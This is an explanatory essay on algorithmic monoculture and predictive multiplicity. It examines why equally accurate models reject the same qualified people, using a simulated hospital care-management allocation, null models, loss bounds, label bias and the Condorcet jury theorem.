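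A failure can be a mistake or a rejection, and rejecting a qualified person is both. Suppose three employers each reject half of all qualified applicants. If their decisions were independent, one in eight qualified applicants would be expected to be rejected by all three. If the observed share is 25%, the ratio of observed to expected is 2. A ratio of 1 is what independent decisions would produce, and a ratio of 0 means that nobody fails everywhere. The researchers wanted a relative measure partly because high overall accuracy can distract from the few people whom every model fails.

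*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) uses a similar baseline because the models' ordinary error rates would otherwise hide any homogenization. In each of its datasets, three models were all correct or all wrong about the same case more often than the baseline predicts. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* applies this idea to real job applications and also finds that more applicants are rejected every time than would be expected by chance.

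The ratio becomes hard to interpret when there are many models. In Collection A, each allocation rejects about 32% of the qualified people. With three allocations, the expected share of qualified people rejected every time is about 3% and the actual share is about 27%, a ratio of roughly 9. With ten allocations from the same collection, the expected share falls to one in 100,000 while the actual share is still about 26%, so the ratio rises to roughly 26,000. Ratios are therefore comparable only between studies with the same number of decision-makers and similar rejection rates.

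### How much agreement to expect

Dividing by an expected rate also requires choosing how to calculate that rate. One option is to assume that the models are independent and have known error rates, but Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that the results can change drastically under a different assumption. They call the chosen baseline a null model. It describes how often models would agree if nothing linked them except the factors the analyst has decided to allow for.

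Suppose two models each decide 80% of cases correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right or both wrong 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Suppose instead that half the cases are easy and both models always get them right, while each model gets 60% of the hard cases right, independently of the other. Each model is still 80% accurate, but they match 76% of the time. An analyst who adjusts only for accuracy would report eight percentage points of excess agreement, which would disappear after also adjusting for difficulty.

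Jo and colleagues measured excess correlation in the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. They found strong excess correlation using two baselines from earlier research, neither of which accounts for some questions being harder than others. They then used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

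This result does not establish that the models are independent, because the difficulties came from the same models' answers. Jo and colleagues write that measuring monoculture is "hard precisely when there truly is monoculture", and their second experiment illustrates this. They trained 57 models to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which one would expect to make similar mistakes. When the researchers analysed the random forests alone, the excess correlation between them looked like noise, because the method had classified the cases they all got wrong as hard. After the researchers added other kinds of models, which got some of those cases right, the correlation between the random forests appeared.

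Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain any pattern of agreement. One such null model sorts cases into types, one for each possible combination of right and wrong answers from the models being compared. Within a type, each model is either always right or always wrong, so no correlation is left to explain. They recommend that analysts choose null models on theoretical grounds, compare results under several reasonable ones and investigate any discrepancies. In a dataset of 451 mostly open-weight language models, they found two clusters that matched the models' developers and families better than any specialisation by subject. They took this as evidence of some monoculture, because the null model should not account for agreement that comes from a shared origin.

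The equal-utility benchmark is a null model too. It accounts for the number of places, the number of qualified people and the utility of the selections, and it gives every qualified person the same chance of selection. Suppose that 160 of the 320 qualified patients have records that clearly show their need and a 95% chance of a place, while the other 160 have ambiguous records and a 42% chance. The expected number of qualified patients selected is still 219, but the benchmark rises from 0.80 to 0.85. The observed consistency is 0.95, so the apparent excess falls by a third, from 0.15 to 0.10. At the extreme, an analyst could set each patient's chance to the share of models that select them. The benchmark would then equal the observed consistency, and the rejection of a qualified patient by every model would count as an expected result.

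Someone studying whether different models could do better with the same records should allow for ambiguous records, but someone studying whether scarcity and imperfect accuracy are enough to explain who is left out should not, because ambiguous records are one of the possible causes. The equal-utility benchmark suits the second purpose. It also avoids the circularity in the random forest experiment, because it bases patients' qualifications on later outcomes and takes only utility from the models.

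Pairwise consistency also depends on who is in the candidate pool. Adding 1,000 healthy people whom every model rejects to a pool of 1,000 raises consistency from 0.95 to 0.975, although each model still selects the same 250 people. Rescaling against a lottery only partly corrects for this, since the rescaled value still rises from 0.87 to 0.89. Rescaling against the equal-utility benchmark works better here, because the benchmark rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and the rescaled value stays at about 0.75.

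No similar correction exists for the choice of models. If 900 of a researcher's 1,000 models are near-copies of one another, 81% of random pairs will consist of two near-copies, and consistency will be high no matter how much the other 100 differ.

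## The hospital experiment: who is never selected

Near-copies can make a set of models look more uniform than it is, so it matters how researchers collect the models. Jain and colleagues collected theirs in four ways. They simulated a hospital with a limited number of places in a care programme, used each model in turn to fill the places, and counted the patients who needed a place but didn't get one under any model.

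### The patients and the programme

The data come from a programme at a large academic hospital, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The programme, called "high-risk care management", gave patients with complex needs extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The main sample had 49,618 patients seen between 2013 and 2015. A commercial algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and it referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

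The original records contain private health information, so the researchers released a synthetic dataset instead, according to the REFORMS *Checklist for reporting ML-based science*, a reporting standard that its developers tried out on this study. Watson-Daniels and colleagues, who used the same dataset, call it semi-synthetic and say that it closely mirrors the original.

The dataset links each patient's information from one year to their health in the next. Jain and colleagues counted patients as qualified if they had enough active chronic illnesses in the second year. They tried minimums of one, two and three, which 55%, 32% and 19% of patients met.

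This definition measures illness, which is not quite the same as how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding the patients who would benefit most is a difficult causal problem, and that health systems avoid it by assuming those patients are the ones with the greatest needs. The definition also treats a patient with two illnesses and a patient with seven as equally qualified if the minimum is two.

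All the models used the same 23 columns of data: sex, age in seven bands, whether the patient had hypertension, the number of active illnesses in the first year, and costs in 13 categories such as pharmacy and emergency care. Race was not included. Obermeyer and colleagues used 149 features in their models, so a patient whom no model selected in the simulation might have stood out in the fuller records.

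Jain and colleagues split the dataset at random into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They fitted models to the training data and used the validation data to decide which models were good enough. They made ten splits and drew 25 groups of 1,000 candidates from the test data in each, which gave 250 simulations. The hospital had places for 10%, 25% or 50% of the candidates. Combining these three selection rates with three definitions of "qualified" gave nine settings.

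### Four ways to find good models

The researchers measured loss by cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what actually happened. If a model gives a patient a 90% chance of being qualified and the patient is qualified, the loss for that patient is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the model gives the same patient a 10% chance, the loss is about 2.3. When 32% of patients were qualified, the average loss was about 0.28, the same as if a model had given every patient's actual outcome a probability of 76%.

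Each Rashomon set contained the models whose validation loss was within 0.01 of the best model's. Raising the loss from 0.28 to 0.29 lowers that 76% to about 75%, so the models in each set were close in quality.

The first way of finding models was to vary the features. The researchers used a program called FasterRisk to build simple scoring formulas, each of which adds up whole-number points for a limited number of features. One formula might use hypertension and pharmacy costs, and another might use age and emergency visits. This produced 1,674 models when 32% of patients were qualified.

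The other three methods used neural networks. For bootstrapping, the researchers trained networks on different random samples of the training records, which gave 997 models. For shuffling, they trained a network by passing through the training records many times and reshuffling them between passes. They counted the network's predictions after each pass as a separate model, which gave 959 models.

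For weight perturbation, the researchers started from a trained network and chose a patient in the validation data. They then adjusted the network's weights to raise that patient's score, stopping when the loss exceeded the tolerance. Repeating this for other patients gave 999 models.

The methods differ in how much of the training they repeat. Feature subsets and bootstrapping train new models from scratch. Shuffling produces successive snapshots of a network as it learns, and perturbation produces altered versions of a trained network. The last two methods probably yield models that resemble one another, whereas a hospital that bought products from four unrelated companies would not be choosing among versions of one network.

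Jain and colleagues applied the tolerance separately within each method, comparing each model with the best one from the same method. The methods' average losses were close, ranging from 0.279 for the scoring formulas to 0.290 for the perturbed networks.

### Qualified patients whom no model selects

With 250 places for 1,000 patients, 320 of them qualified, the four methods gave these results:

| Method | Models | Distinct allocations | Pairwise consistency |
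|---|---|---|---|
| Feature subsets | 1,674 | 502 | 0.95 |
| Bootstrapped data | 997 | 997 | 0.97 |
| Shuffled data order | 959 | 75 | 0.99 |
| Weight perturbation | 999 | 54 | 0.99 |
| All equal-utility allocations | – | – | 0.80 |

Jain and colleagues found that, depending on the method, between 15% and 30% of the 320 qualified patients (48 to 96 people) never got a place from any model.

According to the consistency figures, two scoring formulas had about 225 of their 250 names in common on average, two bootstrapped networks about 235, and two shuffled or perturbed networks about 245. Two random equal-utility allocations would share only about 150.

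The never-selected figures are easier to judge next to the number of qualified patients a single model misses, a comparison the researchers do not make. A single model gave about 219 of its 250 places to qualified patients, so it missed about 101 of the 320, or 32%. Seventy of those misses were unavoidable, because there were 70 more qualified patients than places. The other 31 or so occurred because the model gave places to patients who were not qualified.

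Each model misses all the patients whom no model selects. Comparing the never-selected share with the 32% of qualified patients whom a single model misses therefore shows what proportion of that model's misses the other models selected. The method that left out the fewest people left out 15% of qualified patients, which means the other models selected about half of those whom one model missed. With the method that left out 30%, they selected fewer than a tenth.

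Different models partly succeeded in giving different people a chance, but how far they succeeded depended on how the researchers found the models. Citing only the worst result to argue that variety doesn't help, or only the best to argue that it solves the problem, would overstate the case.

Two independent draws from the equal-utility set would both miss a given qualified patient about 10% of the time. Together they would reach more qualified patients than any of the four collections did, even though each collection had at least 959 models. Such draws are possible only in hindsight.

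A larger number of distinct allocations doesn't necessarily mean that the lists vary more. Bootstrapping produced almost twice as many distinct lists as feature subsets did, but its lists were more alike, with a consistency of 0.97 compared with 0.95. Two lists count as distinct if they differ by a single name, so hundreds of distinct lists can differ only in which of the same few patients near the cut-off they include.

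A larger loss also does not necessarily bring more variety. Weight perturbation had the highest average loss of the four methods, probably because it pushes models to the edge of the tolerance, but it yielded the fewest distinct lists. Feature subsets yielded the most varied lists and only slightly reduced the hospital's utility. Their average utility was 0.873, compared with 0.877 for each of the other methods, a difference of one qualified patient in 250 places.

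Watson-Daniels and colleagues call people "stable" if every good model gives them the same outcome, and they regard this as "strong justification for the given decision". A hospital could truthfully tell a stable patient it rejected that no other model under consideration would have selected them. Yet the qualified patients whom every scoring formula rejected were stable across those formulas, and all of them went on to have at least two active chronic illnesses. Their stability shows that their rejection didn't depend on the choice of formula, but it doesn't show that they needed the programme less than the patients who got in.

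### When places are scarcer or more plentiful

The number of qualified patients that every model in a collection rejects cannot exceed the number that any single one of them rejects. That limit varied greatly with the number of places and the definition of "qualified". The next table compares the setting above with the two extremes. A perfect selection gives every place to a qualified patient as long as any remain unselected.

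| Places | Qualified patients | Missed by a perfect selection | Missed by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 550 | 82% | about 82% |
| 250 | 320 | 22% | about 32% |
| 500 | 190 | 0% | about 4% |

When 550 patients are qualified for 100 places, 450 must go without. The models were very accurate, and nearly everyone they selected was qualified, so a single model missed hardly more qualified patients than a perfect selection would. But the methods differed in how much their models' selections overlapped. Two scoring formulas shared about 70 of their 100 patients on average, while two perturbed networks shared almost all of theirs.

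Missing most of the qualified patients does not necessarily mean the models chose badly. A patient needed only one chronic illness to qualify. The models gave their highest scores to patients who seemed almost certain to have at least one, and many of those patients probably had several. A doctor with 100 places might also choose the patients with the most illnesses, and would then leave out the same mildly ill patients every time. Because the definition of "qualified" treats one illness the same as several, the never-selected share includes both patients whom the models misjudged and patients who had a weaker claim to a place.

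The setting with 500 places avoids most of this difficulty, because it had more than enough places for all 190 qualified patients, each of whom had at least three chronic illnesses. A typical model rejected about eight of the 190 by ranking them in the bottom half of the candidates. This is a small number, but a shortage of places cannot explain why they were rejected.

The figure of about 4% for one model is an estimate from the equal-utility benchmark for pairwise consistency, which was 0.60 in this setting. That benchmark implies that a typical model selected about 182 of the 190 qualified patients, so at most about eight can have been rejected by every model.

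This setting also had the largest gap between the models' consistency (0.94 to 0.99 under the four methods) and the equal-utility benchmark (0.60), yet very few qualified patients were shut out. This is because almost two thirds of the places went to unqualified patients. The equal-utility draw spreads those places evenly over all 810 unqualified patients, while the models gave them to much the same people each time. Most of the excess agreement was therefore about unqualified patients, and a reader who looked only at consistency would have wrongly identified this setting as the most harmful.

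The hospital's real programme was closer to the setting with 100 places, at least for automatic enrolment. If only the top 3% got in and 19% were qualified, even a perfect selection would leave out 84% of the qualified patients. But doctors could also enrol patients who scored lower, and they had information about those patients that was not in the algorithm's data. The simulation does not include this second route, so a patient whom every simulated model rejected might still have entered the real programme.

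### The race and age of selected patients

Jain and colleagues tested two other benefits that people hope to get from having several good models to choose from. One is more equal treatment of racial groups in selection. Obermeyer and colleagues had found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score from the hospital's algorithm. Jain and colleagues therefore divided the average number of active chronic illnesses among selected Black patients by the average among selected White patients. They took a ratio above 1 as a sign that Black patients had to be sicker to be selected.

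With 250 places and 320 qualified patients, the lowest ratio they found was 1.12 under feature subsets and bootstrapping, 1.18 under perturbation and 1.19 under shuffling. For comparison, they constructed an equal-utility allocation with a ratio of 0.86. It took qualified patients first and then unqualified ones, ordered each group by number of illnesses, and alternated between Black and White patients to break ties. An equally useful selection without the disparity was therefore possible, but none of the models produced it.

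This result depends heavily on the setting. When there were only 100 places, the feature subsets included a selection with a ratio below 1 under all three definitions of "qualified". Under two of them, its ratio was lower than that of the constructed allocation.

The ratio is also a rough measure of discrimination. With 500 places and 190 qualified patients, the constructed allocation had a ratio of 1.20, even though it ranked patients by illness and used race only to break ties. Applying the same standard to everyone can produce a ratio above 1 if a larger share of Black patients are severely ill. With the same numbers of places and qualified patients, the lowest ratios from the models ranged from 1.25 to 1.30, so another selection could have removed much less of the disparity than the ratios alone suggest.

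The four methods were not designed to look for fair models either. Singh and Castillo note that a model drawn at random from a Rashomon set may be much more discriminatory than the least discriminatory model in it, and that other researchers have developed methods that search directly for the least discriminatory one. Such a search might have found lower ratios at the same accuracy.

The other hoped-for benefit comes from averaging: when good models disagree about a patient, a hospital could average their scores and give the places to the patients with the highest averages. Jain and colleagues found that this selected older patients than a random equal-utility allocation did. Higher rates of illness among older people do not explain the difference, because a random equal-utility allocation selects qualified patients of all ages at the same rate. The averaged model gave qualified younger patients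 fewer places than their numbers would justify.

The researchers measured the spread of ages by Shannon entropy, which is highest when the selected patients are divided evenly among the age bands. With 250 places and 320 qualified patients, entropy was 2.49 for equal-utility allocations and between 2.33 and 2.36 for the models' selections. This is roughly the difference between an even spread over 5.6 age bands and one over 5.1.

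With 100 places and 550 qualified patients, the gap was much wider. Equal-utility allocations had an entropy of 2.56, equivalent to about 5.9 age bands, compared with 1.82, or about 3.5 bands, for feature subsets and 1.84 for bootstrapping. Feature subsets and bootstrapping varied most in which individuals they selected but had the narrowest age spread, so the patients who replaced one another must have been mostly of similar ages. Some of this narrowing may again reflect severity, if the patients with several illnesses were mainly old.

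### What "every model" covers

A model in one of the four collections might select a patient whom every model in another rejects. Jain and colleagues report each method separately, but with 250 places and 320 qualified patients, the share rejected by every model in all four collections can be at most about 15%, the lowest share for any one collection.

The perturbed networks give particularly weak evidence that a patient could not have been selected. The researchers adjusted these networks to raise the scores of patients in the validation data, but the candidates came from the test data. They did not look for a good model that would select a particular candidate. Doing so for each rejected patient would be a more direct test.

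Watson-Daniels and colleagues fully searched a family of linear models on the same public dataset and found that only 1% to 2% of selected patients could lose their place to another near-optimal model. In the later experiment, pairs of scoring formulas disagreed on an average of 10% of the places. These results do not contradict each other, because the studies used different losses and Watson-Daniels and colleagues predicted costs and numbers of illnesses instead of a yes-or-no outcome. But a full search of one family of models can evidently find less variety than a sample from another.

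For most model families, a full search of the Rashomon set is infeasible. Small decision trees are an exception, because a program called TreeFarms can list every tree in the set. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) compares a full list of more than two million trees with the models found by retraining many times. Retraining found nearly the same share of people with conflicting predictions as the full list did, and it found more of the conflicts when the training data also varied. This gives some support to the bootstrapped results in the hospital experiment, although the comparison covers small trees and yes-or-no predictions rather than neural networks and a fixed number of places.

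All 250 simulations also drew on one dataset. Repeating them makes the averages more stable, but another hospital's records, or an employer's, might not give similar results. The algorithm's manufacturer used national data from about 3.7 million patients to confirm the racial bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found, but that test did not examine whether different models reject the same people.

### Ten decision-makers instead of a thousand models

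The never-selected figures understate how many qualified people would be missed in practice, because a patient counts as reached if even one of 1,674 formulas selects them. A hospital would use the list from only one formula, and a person looking for work or a loan might deal with ten organisations.

Suppose 5% of the models would select a particular patient. At least one of 1,674 models would almost certainly do so, and the patient would not be counted as never selected. Yet ten models drawn at random would all reject this patient 60% of the time. If only one of the 1,674 models would select the patient, the chance that any of the ten would do so is about 0.6%.

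The consistency figures show that a second opinion would help little. With 250 places and 320 qualified patients, one scoring formula misses about 102 of the qualified. A second formula's list contains about 25 new names on average. Even if all 25 were qualified, the two formulas together would still miss about 77 qualified patients, or 24%. Two shuffled networks, whose lists differ by only about five names, would together miss at least 30%, barely below the 32% that one network misses alone. Two random equal-utility allocations would miss 10%.

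For ten models from one collection, the share never selected must lie between the result for the whole collection, which was 15% at best, and the result for one model, which was 32%. The share is lower if most of the reachable patients get a place from many of the models, and higher if most get one from only a few unusual models.

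## Why equally accurate models reject the same people

Two models in a Rashomon set may use different features and weights, but both have a loss close to the lowest available. That requirement alone pushes them towards similar scores for most people.

### Low loss keeps scores close

Take all the people who share a particular set of recorded features, and let p be the share of them who are qualified. If a model gives them a score of q, their average cross-entropy loss is

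−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest when q equals p. Any other score adds to it, and the added amount is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, this divergence is at least 2(p − q)². Suppose the best model gives everyone a score of exactly p. The average divergence of a model within 0.01 of its loss is then at most 0.01, so

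average of (p − q)² ≤ 0.01/2 = 0.005

The square root of 0.005 is about 0.07, so the model's scores have a root-mean-square distance of at most 0.07 from the true probabilities. Two such models can err in opposite directions, so their scores can differ by a root-mean-square distance of up to about 0.14.

The calculation assumes that the tolerance holds for the whole population, but developers measure loss on a validation sample. It also assumes that the best model predicts the true probabilities. If the best model's loss is 0.01 above the minimum, the bound on the mean squared difference doubles to 0.01, and scores can differ from the true probabilities by 0.10.

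Changing the loss function makes less difference than one might expect. In *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, Painsky and Wornell (2018) prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence limits the excess loss under any smooth, convex and "proper" loss function, up to a constant. A loss function is proper if the true probability minimises the expected loss. A model whose cross-entropy is close to the theoretical minimum therefore also does well on measures such as squared error.

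Models can also agree closely without being close to the truth. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, compare two models with a third that averages their scores. For squared error, they use the identity

mean squared difference = 4 × (average loss of the two models − loss of the averaged model)

If two models each have a squared error of 0.10 and their average has 0.095, the mean squared difference between them is 0.02, or 0.14 after taking the square root. Two models can therefore differ widely only if averaging them gives a noticeably better model. The identity holds however inaccurate the models are, and Eaton and colleagues extend the argument to a class of losses that includes cross-entropy, though the bound is looser there. If two models each have a cross-entropy 0.01 higher than their average does, their scores can be up to 0.28 apart, twice the distance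 allowed when the best model is exactly right.

The same method shows why developers who never communicate can end up with similar models. Suppose two developers each train 50 models in the same way, on separate samples from the same population, and combine them by regression. If combining 100 models instead of 50 would lower the squared error by only 0.001, the expected mean squared difference between the two developers' results is at most 0.004. Eaton and colleagues prove similar results for neural networks and regression trees, where independently trained models of a given size must mostly agree if making them larger would barely reduce their error.

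These bounds all concern averages, so models can still give a few people very different scores. Raising someone's score from a true probability of 0.15 to 0.60 adds 0.43 to that person's expected loss. A tolerance of 0.01 allows this for any 23 people in a pool of 1,000. If the family of models is flexible enough, almost any rejected patient could get a high score from some model in the Rashomon set. Low loss limits how many such patients a single model can score highly, but it cannot by itself explain why a particular patient never gets a place.

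### How a cut-off hides small differences

The top-k rule turns differences in score into differences in outcome only when someone crosses the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.60 and a patient's score varies from model to model in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. With a mean score of 0.50, the patient is two standard deviations below the cut-off, and 2.3% of models select them. With a mean of 0.40, the patient is four below, and 0.003% of models do. If a share s of models select someone, the chance that m independently drawn models all reject them is (1 − s)^m:

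| Standard deviations below the cut-off | Share of models that select the person | Chance that 10 models all reject them | Chance that 1,000 models all reject them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 18% | practically 0 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 79% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 3 | 0.13% | 98.7% | 26% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 99.97% | 97% |

A patient two standard deviations below the cut-off has only about a one in five chance of getting a place from at least one of ten models, but is almost certain to get one from at least one of a thousand. For a patient four standard deviations below, a thousand models are hardly better than ten.

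The spread of the scores matters as much as their average. If a patient's average score is 0.10 below the cut-off, it is two standard deviations away when the standard deviation is 0.05 and four when it is 0.025. Halving the spread therefore raises the chance that all thousand models reject the patient from one in ten billion to 97%. A method that produces models with only slightly different scores can leave many people rejected by every model, when at least one model in a more varied collection would accept them.

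The cut-off also varies from model to model, so the relevant spread is the spread of the gap between the person's score and the cut-off. This can be smaller or larger than the spread of the score alone.

The figures for a thousand models also assume that each model is drawn independently. If 990 of the models were exact copies of the other ten, a patient would have no better chance than with the ten alone. The normal distribution is another simplification, which makes large jumps in score extremely rare. A developer who searched for a model that favoured a particular patient might still find one.

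### What the features do not reveal

Even a model with perfect probabilities rejects many qualified people if its features contain too little information about them. Suppose 100 patients each have a 15% chance of being qualified, given everything in their records. A perfectly calibrated model, one whose scores match the share of people who prove to be qualified, gives each of them a score of 0.15. If the cut-off is 0.60, it rejects all 100, including the roughly 15 who are qualified.

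If the 100 records are identical, no model that uses only those records can separate the 15 from the other 85. Moving the whole group above the cut-off would give places to about 15 qualified patients, but it would displace 100 patients with probabilities of at least 0.60, of whom 60 or more are likely to be qualified.

Many patients in the hospital experiment were in roughly this position. With 250 places and 320 qualified patients, a typical model rejected 750 patients, of whom about 101, or 13%, were qualified. Rejected patients just below the cut-off were much more likely than that to be qualified, so others must have been less likely.

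New information can help some qualified patients whom a new model alone cannot. For example, a blood test might come back positive for 20 of the 100 patients, 12 of them qualified, and negative for the other 80, three of them qualified. A model that includes the test result can score the patients who tested positive at 0.60, which brings 12 of the 15 qualified patients up to the cut-off. The scores of the other three fall to about 0.04, further below the cut-off than before.

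More cases of the same kind can resolve differences between models' scores, but they cannot replace a missing feature. Suppose two models give a group of 1,000 patients average scores of 0.30 and 0.50. A developer can compare these averages with the share of the group that turns out to be qualified, then correct the model that is further off. Such corrections make the models more accurate and more alike, but they don't help qualified patients whom both models correctly score at 0.15, because the models still lack the feature that would distinguish these patients from unqualified ones.

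Jain and colleagues suspect that the features are less informative about some groups than others. They give the example of minority patients with little access to preventive care or more exposure to environmental hazards. A model cannot account for either factor if the data do not record it.

### Errors in labels and records

A label is the outcome a developer trains a model to predict. If the label measures the wrong thing, every accurate model learns the same mistake. Obermeyer and colleagues found this mistake in the commercial algorithm the hospital used. The algorithm predicted healthcare costs, and the hospital treated high predicted costs as a sign of great need. But Black patients had less access to care, so their costs were lower than those of equally sick White patients, and an algorithm could predict costs well and still underestimate how sick Black patients were.

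Two patients may each have four chronic illnesses, but one receives $8,000 of care in a year and the other receives $6,000 because the second patient finds it harder to see a doctor. A model that predicts both costs correctly ranks the first patient higher. Another developer's equally accurate model will rank them the same way, whatever features it uses.

A biased label can exclude the better model from the Rashomon set. Suppose 60% of the patients in a group need a programme, but only 40% are recorded as needing it because doctors miss the rest. A model that scores the group at 0.60 is right about need, but its average loss on the recorded labels is 0.081 higher for these patients than it would be with a score of 0.40. If the group makes up 15% of all patients, this adds 0.012 to the overall loss. With a tolerance of 0.01, the model falls outside the set even if it matches the best one on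 everyone else. Testing more models against the same labels will not reveal the problem.

Replacing costs with a better label may not solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues trained their models to predict chronic illness instead of costs and left out race. Even so, among equally sick patients, Black patients got systematically lower scores than White patients across all the equally good models. One likely reason is that 13 of the 23 features were past costs. Such features make a patient who received little care in the first year look healthier, even if the second-year label is correct. Undiagnosed illnesses could also be missing from both the features and the label.

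Some patients can score lower than others who are equally sick even when their records contain no errors. A model with incomplete information gives people scores close to the average for others with similar records. If a group's records resemble those of healthier people, its members will therefore score lower than equally sick patients elsewhere. Whether or not the records contain errors, switching to another model trained on the same data is unlikely to help them.

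### Good models that sampling misses

Researchers usually cannot examine a whole Rashomon set, and a patient rejected by a thousand sampled models may be accepted by one they did not sample. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, studied the largest possible set. They treat a model as a list of yes-or-no decisions, one for each person in the data, so there are 2^N possible models for N people. The set contains every model whose accuracy is within the tolerance of the best possible model's. They find that the set grows very quickly as the tolerance increases, and that a person's chance of having their decision reversed depends partly on how certain the prediction is.

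Even a simple case allows an enormous number of models with nearly the same accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 15% chance of being qualified. The most accurate model rejects everyone. Accepting one person adds 0.70 to the expected number of mistakes, because the chance of being wrong about them rises from 15% to 85%. A tolerance of one percentage point allows ten more expected mistakes, enough to accept any 14 people. There are about 10^31 ways to choose the 14, and each person is in 1.4% of them. For any given person, a random sample of a thousand of these models would almost certainly include at least one that accepts them.

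Almost no one is therefore rejected by every model in this case, but for an uninteresting reason. When everyone has the same chance of being qualified, any choice of 14 people is arbitrary. Ordinary training methods fit patterns across many people and would hardly ever produce such a list, and a flexible family of models may include many lists that no developer would deploy. Experiments with sampled models therefore usually show only that no model from our training methods selected this patient, which is very different from showing that no good model would.

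Samples can miss a good deal of disagreement even when the models are much simpler. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* used a full list of small decision trees and found that, for 52% of people, at least two trees disagreed. A sample of 500 trees showed disagreement about only 44%. So at least 15% of the people on whom all 500 trees agreed would have received a different prediction from some tree on the full list.

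How much equally accurate models disagree also depends on how researchers vary the training. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained sets of 100 neural networks on five datasets of sounds, digits, waveforms and images. They varied only the random starting weights in one set, only the order of the training data in another, and only the dropout, which temporarily switches off random parts of a network during training, in a third. Varying the starting weights often gave fewer networks within the tolerance than varying the data order or the dropout, but those networks disagreed more, so a large collection of good models may contain less variety than a small one.

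Jain and colleagues describe shuffling, which produced some of the networks in the hospital experiment, as an efficient way to approximate the variation that comes from different starting weights. Results from Apicella and colleagues suggest that it may capture only part of that variation, although their tasks did not involve scarce places. With 250 places and 320 qualified patients, only 5% of qualified patients got a place from some shuffled networks but not others. The share was 8% for perturbed networks, 41% for bootstrapped networks and 80% for formulas with different features. Some of the unanimity among the shuffled networks therefore came from how the researchers produced them.

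### Why a thousand models are not a thousand witnesses

The hospital results show that rejection by a thousand models can be only slightly stronger evidence that someone is unqualified than rejection by one. Before any model has scored them, 32% of patients are qualified. Among those whom one model rejects, the share is about 13%. If ten models each provided independent evidence of this quality, only about one in 140,000 patients rejected by all ten would be qualified. But all 959 shuffled networks rejected the same qualified patients, about 91 of them. Each network rejects exactly 750 people, so the networks can't have unanimously rejected more than 750. At least 12% of the people they unanimously rejected were therefore qualified, barely less than after a single rejection. For the 997 bootstrapped networks, the share was at least 7%.

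Philosophers have studied the same problem in juries. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches certainty as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that real jurors all see the same evidence. If the wind had blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, for example, a larger jury would not discover this. They prove that when jurors share the same evidence, the reliability of a majority verdict approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

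Suppose the evidence points the right way 90% of the time, and each juror interprets it correctly 80% of the time. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, one juror's vote is right 74% of the time. A unanimous jury of ten is right 90% of the time, and so is a unanimous jury of a thousand. If each juror had instead seen independent evidence and was right 74% of the time, a unanimous jury of ten would be wrong only about once in 35,000 cases. *Jury theorems*, a later survey, concludes that the claim that very large groups are infallible is "incorrect in almost all real applications".

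In the hospital experiment, the patients' features are the shared evidence and the models are the jurors. If a patient's records imply a 15% chance of being qualified, that chance is still 15% after a thousand models have processed them. The models also learn from much the same training data, so unlike the jurors in Dietrich and List's model, they can share mistakes in interpreting the evidence.

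Models can agree even about cases whose outcomes are pure chance. In another experiment, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 cases. The data were artificial, and half the cases had outcomes as unpredictable as a coin toss. The trees largely gave the same predictions even for that half, because they had all learned the same random patterns in the data. When each tree was trained on a fresh dataset instead, the trees disagreed as expected. Training just 200 trees on resampled versions of the original data also revealed much of this disagreement.

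The same paper nevertheless recommends using disagreement to decide which cases need human oversight. Its "conflict ratio" is the share of good models that disagree with the majority about a person. The ratio is 0 for all 15 qualified patients who scored 0.15, so a doctor who reviewed only cases with a high ratio would never see them.

A model's error includes variance, which is how much its predictions change when the developer retrains it, and bias, which is how far their average is from the truth. Disagreement between models reveals only the variance. Suppose a patient's true probability is 0.60, and the models' scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The squared bias is 0.16 and the variance is 0.0009, so disagreement reflects less than 1% of the models' squared error. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that this makes common methods of measuring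 a model's uncertainty incomplete. In one of their examples, a group of neural networks consistently misjudges part of a curve where the data contain almost no noise. The networks disagree little there, and the method wrongly attributes their error to randomness in the data.

Even the variance across models depends on choices that have nothing to do with the person. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses networks that differ only in their random starting weights. These networks agree when the training data fully determine a prediction, even if real uncertainty remains. Otherwise, their disagreement depends on the scale of the starting weights, and doubling that scale quadruples the variance. A developer could therefore make a prediction about the same patient look more or less certain by changing that scale.

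Errors that all models share affect who gets a place only if they are larger for some people than for others. *Wrong Together* (2026) found a similar difference in models that simulate how people in different countries answer questions. Disagreement between the models predicted errors in comparisons between countries better than errors in a single country's answers. To correct the shared errors, the researchers estimated the bias for each question from seven countries where they knew the true answers. Subtracting that bias from the predictions for other countries reduced the average error from 0.194 to 0.129, while subtracting a correction from unrelated questions raised it to 0.246. The improvement came from known answers to the same questions, which could not have been inferred from disagreement between the models.

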